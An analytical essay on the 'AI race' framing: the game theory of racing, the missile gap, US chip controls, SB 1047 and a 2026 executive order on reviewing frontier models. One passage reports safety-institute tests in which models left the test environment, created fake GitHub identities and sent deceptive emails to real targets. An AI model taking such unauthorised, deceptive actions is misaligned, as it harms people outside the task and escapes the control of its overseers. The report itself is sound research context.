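The chances of disaster are identical in all three cases, so two people can agree on every technical risk and still disagree about whether to rush, because their beliefs about the payoffs determine which game they think they are playing. Experts disagree about which game it is. A 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has "A prisoner's dilemma" in its title, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. In the example where second place is worth nothing, going fast is always better until the loss from a disaster reaches about 277, and being careful is always better once the loss exceeds 800. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out.

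A mistaken belief can also do the most damage in the trust dilemma. Suppose a disaster would really mean a loss of 400, but one developer believes the loss would be 100 and therefore goes fast. The other developer, who knows the true figure, now does best by going fast too, and both get −40 instead of 41. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would have raced anyway. If second place is worth 90, the rival of a mistaken developer still does better by staying careful. Race language can therefore create a race between developers who would be careful if they trusted each other.

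There is some evidence that people choose less safe development when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but each unsafe choice added to the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Attitudes to risk only partly explained unsafe choices; early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Unlike the risk in the experiment, an AI disaster could also harm a careful rival. The experiment also did not vary whether participants thought of the contest as a race.

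### The self-fulfilling argument

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict between countries more likely. Talking about a race could help start one, and could do harm even if no race followed, because people who think they are racing may see ethical questions as obstacles. Thilo Hagendorff drew on this argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), warning that developers might discard ethical considerations entirely as "impediments".

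Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not deny that there was real competition behind the rhetoric. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people, and China had just announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked researchers to describe the rush to build AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. In their paper, they warn about what might happen but do not measure whether race language had changed anyone's pace.

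Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first.

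He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become true. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may conclude that they must race too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a related paper, gives an example of how this could begin. The American AI Action Plan, whose opening line described a race for global dominance, came out during a 2025 conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there. A Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

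This evidence is relevant because it concerns how American wording affected an argument inside China, but it is one participant's impression and does not show that any Chinese decision changed. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so Chinese ambition helped to produce the American language. Chinese officials have also had to respond to American limits on chip exports, which would have hurt Chinese companies whatever American officials said. Race language may have helped to justify those limits, and if so, it affected China through policy.

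If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between American companies, they would still compete for customers, investors and staff even if the talk of China stopped. But they could no longer argue that rules slowing all of them equally would let China win.

### People racing and situations that reward racing

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions the race description with an argument that does not depend on what China wants. In a 2023 essay for Time, she wrote that one side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so even a purely selfish person could lose by rushing. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would.

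Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions who play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments can be building AI as fast as possible even if speed is a bad strategy for them. Grace objects to two excuses that depend on confusing the two. One is that winning matters so much that it justifies serious harm to other people. The other is that trying to coordinate is pointless because the other side's incentives have committed it to winning.

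In her own analogy, cities haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse inside first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

The distinction is sound, and it corrects the common error of treating the companies' speed as proof that going fast benefits them. The Trojan horse is less convincing as a model of AI, since soldiers hidden in a rival's horse would attack only the rival, while an AI that its developers could not control might harm everyone. In the worked example, a developer facing a fast rival reduces the chance of disaster only from 20 to 15 percent by being careful, and gives up any chance of first place. The less a developer's own caution protects it, the more reason it has to go fast if others will not slow down. Grace's thin ice analogy captures this better because everyone is on the same ice.

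She also notes that the people racing can have different payoffs from everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, but it may matter little to most people. Those researchers and investors can therefore be in a real race even if "race" describes the public's interest poorly.

### The case that the race is real

The most persuasive defence of describing AI development as a race drops the claim that it has a finish line. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones, which have no clear end and in which a loser can catch up. In an indefinite race, one's position matters at every moment. Their example is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War. After Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, neither country could secure a permanent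 lead, but each feared being weaker at any point.

They argue that AI is a race of this kind. A country that gets economically transformative AI first could grow much faster than its rival, and in a long war the larger industrial economy tends to win, as it did in the Second World War. Even a brief period of Chinese parity could be dangerous, because if Xi Jinping believed that China had caught up but would soon fall behind again, he might think he had only a short time to take military action against Taiwan. They borrow the historian Nick Mulder's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for this pressure to act now or never.

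The argument is a stronger reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh than to Grace. The balance of power can matter even if China is not seeking AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry in AI is inevitable for now. Pointing out that AI has no finish line also does little to counter the argument, because Prasad and Welch agree.

But a lead that a rival can reverse also makes second place less disastrous. Suppose that in the worked example second place is worth 60 and a disaster means a loss of 100. If both developers are careful, each gets 76.4, more than the 70 that either would get by going fast alone. Against a fast rival, a developer gets 36 by being careful and 44 by going fast. Each does best by matching the other, so a damaging but temporary loss is a reason not to slow down alone. It is also a reason to seek an agreement to slow down together, which people tend to dismiss when AI is described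 as a race.

Prasad and Welch's historical examples also support a different conclusion from the one they draw. Mulder describes Chinese Nationalists in 1937 who preferred to fight Japan at once because Japan was growing stronger every year, and Japanese leaders in 1941 who attacked the United States because they expected to become more dependent on it. In both cases the pressure to fight came from expecting to be weaker later. A steadily growing American lead in AI could give Chinese leaders the same expectation. Prasad and Welch may be right that a large lead deters an attack, but building that lead could be dangerous too.

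Others defend racing by arguing that the first mover would take everything. Another Lowy Institute article describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Racing makes sense if the first mover's advantage is permanent. But if knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson say, the advantage is probably temporary, and each government has less reason to launch an unsafe system than it believes.

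Prasad and Welch argue that the United States should extend its lead unless concerns about existential safety become overwhelming. Much of their disagreement with Grace is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, which the word "race" leaves out.

### The missile gap

A false belief about a rival has led the United States to speed up a weapons programme before. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls, in its discussion of AI, that American policymakers began to fear in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was outpacing them. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. The following year, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy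 campaigned on it in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about how many missiles his factories were making.

In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviet force had between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the gap was in America's favour.

By then the missile build-up had accelerated. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but had expanded the missile programmes under pressure from Congress and the press. In March 1961, Kennedy asked for more submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that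 the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The false belief explains the start of this build-up better than its size. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, a month before Kennedy asked for more missiles, and the Air Force installed most of its Minuteman missiles after the September estimate. The Air Force wanted them, companies profited from making them, and a president who had campaigned on the gap could not easily cut the programme. McNamara also had a reason to blame poor information, since otherwise he would have had to say that his department kept building missiles after it knew there was no gap.

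The missile gap also involved a wrong number from analysts, and anyone who believed it had reason to be alarmed, whether or not they thought of the situation as a race. The case is therefore good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can lead a country to build weapons faster and its rival to build more in response, but weaker evidence that the word "race" can do so without such a mistake.

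A similar error about AI could be harder to correct. Satellites can photograph data centres, as they once photographed launch sites, but they cannot show what a company is training there or how close it is to AGI.

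## The race with China in American policy, 2017 to 2025

Between 2017 and 2025, American companies and officials cited a race with China to argue for military spending, for stopping chip sales to China, for resuming them, and for removing safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some of these campaigns succeeded, others achieved only a fraction of their goals, and one lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1.

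### China's plan and the American reaction

In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence contractors noticed it immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) observes that the plan still features in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. Some of the alarm was a reaction to new information about a rival's target, and would have followed however the plan was described.

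The press was already describing AI as a competition before the plan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for such descriptions. The number of articles containing them grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the plan. However, the count included competition between companies and "battles" for talent, so the peak doesn't show that journalists already saw a race with China.

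CSET also recorded why people used the frame. Most were explaining the state of the world, while a growing share were arguing for change or criticising the frame itself. In the United States, the people arguing for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. This could mean that people choose the frame out of self-interest, or that the people who know most about AI and defence are the most worried.

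In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the race with China to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and argued that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind them. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years after his testimony, but it had passed none before either. The two parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and let individuals sue, which is enough to explain the deadlock without China.

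In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended more federal research money, tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, and a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but remained far below the recommended increase.

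Companies that pushed for more government spending on AI also received some of it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. But AI was improving quickly, and the defence department would probably have bought more of it even without a particular rival.

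### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), this was a decisive shift towards limiting the computing power behind frontier AI, and further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024. The 2022 restrictions were meant to slow China's AI development, whereas most policies justified by a race are meant to speed up development at home.

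Three weeks earlier, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had expressed the race frame plainly when he said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The bureau gave narrower official reasons, saying that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, make military decisions faster and commit human rights abuses.

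Defenders of the controls reply to critics of the race frame that the dangers were real, whatever anyone called the situation. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) makes a theoretical version of this argument, attributing the rivalry to the difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian uses of AI. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets, so a government cannot safely assume that a rival's purchases are harmless.

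In a letter on a different subject, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) recalled that the United States restricted exports of supercomputers in the 1990s, when few people spoke of an AI race. Security concerns were therefore enough to produce some controls on powerful computers, but they may not explain a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, which goes further than keeping chips out of weapons. The race frame probably affected how broad the chip controls were more than whether they existed.

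The backgrounds of the people behind the controls also make the policy harder to explain by rhetoric alone. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at Schmidt's commission. CSET's study of frames warned that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" and could lead great powers to neglect safety. The officials who worked on the controls did not write the study, but a person could consistently agree with both.

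Biden's officials do seem to have believed in the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* recounts that, according to Axios reporters writing in January 2025, every background conversation with the officials came back to China, whatever they said in public. If they had used the argument only to win over the public, they would have had less need of it in private. But they were still talking to journalists, and by then ChatGPT had made them more worried about AGI than they had been when they wrote the controls.

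The controls made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable. Chris McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, points out that Chinese AI chips no longer come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most American AI chips. Chinese developers responded with better software, models that need less computing power, and chips that complied with the rules. Phenomenal World (2025) therefore thinks it no less likely that the restrictions encouraged innovation in China than that they held it back.

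Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's. Some of that gap comes from the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies would have spent on data centres even without American export controls on chips. The controls probably slowed the growth of Chinese computing power. It is uncertain whether they slowed Chinese AI by as much, because nobody knows how hard Chinese developers would have worked on efficiency if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

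### What SB 1047 required

Within the United States, people more often used the race frame to argue against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to national rivalry and American values, and that several senators then made the same connection. That order is weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded anyone, since witnesses usually speak before senators question them. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, cautioned against adopting regulations like China's. His warning is in tension with the claim that rules would let China win, because American rules are less of a handicap if China also regulates AI heavily.

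The argument got its hardest test in California, over State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dealt with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; and comparable harm from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

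Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who reported violations. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

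The bill required neither a licence nor a waiting period. A developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, so the state would not have examined the model before release. Any delay would have come from the developer's own testing, legal caution, or a decision that the model was too dangerous to release. Senator Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that AI companies had already publicly committed to the safety evaluations the bill required. For a company that kept those commitments, the effect on pace would probably have been small.

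Late amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### How the bill's opponents invoked China

Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, paid for stopsb1047.com, a website urging Californians to tell their representatives that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm argued in a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024 that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. As evidence, it cited a New York Times article from the week before. It also listed China among the places California might lose developers to.

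But the letter rests mostly on other arguments. Andreessen Horowitz began it with seven objections, none of them about China: the bill would reach startups, threaten criminal penalties, create new liability, harm California's economy, be too vague, demand an excessive "kill switch", and favour companies that keep their models private over those that publish them. The firm would have had these reasons to oppose the bill even if China had no AI industry. The letter was about an earlier version of the bill, and the amendments met some of the firm's complaints.

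OpenAI's letter of August 21 (OpenAI, 2024) mentioned China by name once, saying that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". OpenAI was using competition as an argument for regulation by Congress rather than California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This describes the letter accurately, although a company can accept what a rule requires and still object to who makes it.

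The bill had support from people with long experience of national security, including Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and he wanted tighter chip controls. His company was still willing to accept safety rules at home.

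### What the governor's veto message said

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China and uses the word "race" once, where he writes that adaptability matters "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

| Argument against the bill | Who made it | Newsom's response |
|---|---|---|
| China would take the lead | Andreessen Horowitz | No mention |
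| National security is a federal matter | OpenAI | Disagreed; California may need to act alone |
| The size threshold is arbitrary | Andreessen Horowitz | Agreed that size is a poor test, for a different reason |
| The bill would hold back innovation | Both | Partly agreed |
| It interferes with trade between states | Andreessen Horowitz | No mention |

Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. These two complaints are consistent if the rules should depend on how people use a model. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

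Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. He thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were more plausible explanations. He may be right, and a veto message is written for the public, so the omission of China does not prove that Newsom never considered it. But Newsom could easily have mentioned China, and he had a more obvious local concern. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and fear that they would move to Texas would explain the veto just as well as fear of losing a race with China.

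Exactly one year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It left out the earlier bill's audits and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. Talk of a race with China had become much louder during that year, so Newsom's two decisions probably differed more because of what the bills required than because of the race.

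### Repeal, a failed ban and the Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but not to get its approval before releasing a model. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to end an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

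R1 could not have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had promised it in its platform the previous July, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. This is the clearest case in these years of people using the race with China to justify a decision they had already made. It is also hard to find any effect of the repeal on the pace of AI, because the order had not delayed any releases.

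Democrats reacted to DeepSeek in similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). He wanted more bipartisan work on AI, while David Sacks drew a different conclusion from the same event.

By May 2025, the race framing appeared across American AI policy. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) noted that in that month the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", the administration acted against the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world, and Trump signed deals to supply American chips to the Gulf. The House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts supporters' warnings that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Despite these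 warnings, the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers, and many campaigners wanted to keep state laws protecting children.

OpenAI's choice of words changed with its audience. Its letter to Wiener in August 2024 named China once. In March 2025, the company sent the Trump administration suggestions for a national AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and on the use of copyrighted material for training. The later document's greater length and national scope do not explain why it tied copyright to China. OpenAI evidently expected this administration to find arguments about China persuasive.

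The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a line about a race for global dominance. It recommended removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state rules and buying more AI for the government. Companies had wanted most of this before the plan and had already committed very large sums to data centres. The plan may have led to earlier permits and contracts, but it consisted mostly of recommendations that agencies still had to act on.

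### One race and opposite policies on chips

The race frame supported both Biden's restrictions on chip sales to China and Trump's loosening of domestic rules. Someone who wants a bigger American lead could favour both policies, since restricting chips slows China and loosening rules may speed up American companies.

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration reversed its policy on selling chips to China by letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a few months after blocking them. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with Biden's export limits. The company argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* also used the race frame against export controls, arguing that poorly communicated controls had led other countries to push out American suppliers.

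The two administrations meant different things by winning. If the first country to reach AGI gains permanent dominance, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival. David Sacks instead defined winning as the world running on American technology, and by that definition selling chips can help the United States win. Several of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was close, which removed much of the reason for export controls. Officials who agreed that the United States should beat China still needed a separate belief about AI to decide how. Even the Trump administration had no settled answer, and AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes factions competing from one decision to the next.

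Interests can explain much of the same reversal. In *When the Chips are Down*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how the technology industry used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's article, which draws heavily on their paper, follows the argument through advertisements, testimony, lobbying documents and officials' careers. It finds that the influential groups under Biden included Schmidt, CSET, the research organisation RAND and Anthropic, which favoured limits on chips. Under Trump, they included Andreessen Horowitz and other investors with close ties to the White House, while Nvidia's wish to sell abroad matched David Sacks's views.

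Policy therefore changed after a change in who had access, while the frame stayed the same. This is the best evidence from the period that the frame did not determine policy by itself. It is weaker evidence that industry rhetoric produced the policies, because even when a decision can be traced to the people who asked for it, officials might have made it anyway. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded CSET and RAND, so its reporting is partly about its own funder's influence.

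Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets aside whether AI is really a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country win one. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the benefits of speed outweigh the new dangers, such as easier cyberattacks and biological weapons.

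Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of deregulation could answer that a slow review might be enough to lose a lead of a few months. Abiri's argument still holds if the lead can be regained just as quickly, which again raises the question of whether coming first brings a permanent advantage. His case against the second assumption is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which one review found to have generally small effects on competitiveness, but AI companies may be more sensitive to delay than car makers or power stations.

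Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai that the race language in the Action Plan's opening line had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. But China's later plans show little sign that the line drew the government into a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026, published eight months after the Action Plan, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

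## The delayed American order on reviewing new models, 2026

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later, he signed a nearly identical order with a shorter review. He used the race frame to explain the delay, although the security frame had led to the order. Reporters obtained the draft and spoke to people on several sides, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most decisions that affect the pace of AI.

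### From "safety" to "security" in 2025

American and British officials had begun to drop the word "safety" more than a year earlier. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. This security concern fits easily with the race frame because the suspected thief is usually a rival.

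Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

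Both institutes kept testing new models. The American one, now called CAISI, had agreed in 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the Commerce Department announced more such agreements in 2026 (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). CAISI also began to evaluate Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which fits the race frame better than its old name did.

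The British institute still studies what people used to call safety problems. In tests in July 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

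The main change in Britain was therefore a narrower remit. Ministers announced it together with the new name, so the name probably publicized the decision to narrow the institute's work rather than causing it.

### How hacking put review on the agenda

AI risk was already being described in security terms when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed the Treasury in April 2026. Anthropic had shared Mythos only with the government and a small group of companies whose software supports banks, the internet and other critical systems. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the White House then reportedly blocked Anthropic from adding more companies. Officials were therefore controlling access to one model case by case before they drafted a general procedure.

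The security frame is clearest in the scope of that procedure. Agencies were to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not have met this definition. Neither the draft nor the signed order contains the words "safety", "China" or "race", although both begin with the statement that the United States leads the world in AI.

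Mythos could have led to the same scope regardless of the framing, since a government that has just learned of a hacking danger will look at hacking first. Companies also had a say. Some industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, Politico reported (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

The security framing may have mattered more for who could support the order. Officials who had spent a year deriding AI safety could back a security measure without appearing to reverse themselves. Vance's language had softened by May 19, when he said the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

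David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that concerns about Mythos were legitimate but that "doomers" were using them to build a permanent bureaucracy, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He also argued that government approval was unnecessary because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He agreed with the order's supporters about the security danger but did not think it required a new role for the government.

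### From the invitations to the signature

On May 19, officials gave companies a summary of the order. Sacks attended briefings that week, and White House staff believed he would support the order. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters had signed a letter asking the president to go further and require tests and approval for powerful models.

On Wednesday, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the following afternoon. That night, Sacks began to object that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning, he called Trump without telling White House staff. He said companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The White House cancelled the ceremony while some executives were on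 their way to Washington.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever.

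Officials worked on the order through the last weekend of May. On Monday, June 1, Trump discussed it with his staff and Sacks, and approved it that night with a review of up to 30 days. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order in private the same day.

### What changed in the text

The draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, as Politico and other outlets reported and as the full text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows. The table compares the draft with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

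| | May draft | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

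Both versions state that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only two notable differences between the versions: the length of the review and the mention of the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, judged that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

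Under the signed order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. A developer could give the government only a week with the model, or no time at all. If it followed every step, it would give the government up to a month, then let the partners use the model for a period that the order does not limit, and only then release it to everyone, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

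For a company that takes part, cutting the maximum from 90 days to 30 could bring a release forward by two months. It also makes the reviewers' job more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, reviewers would have about six models on hand at any time if they kept each one for 90 days, and about two if they kept each one for 30.

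### Why Trump called off the signing

Four people told Politico that the order was delayed partly because some chief executives could not attend the signing at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send someone more junior. The executives' absence could explain why the ceremony was postponed, but not why the review was cut to a third of its length. Trump also eventually signed without a ceremony, so the absences were at most a minor reason.

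Reports of lobbying are more convincing, though they conflict about who lobbied. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That timing doesn't settle who influenced the decision, because Trump could have made it before some of the conversations.

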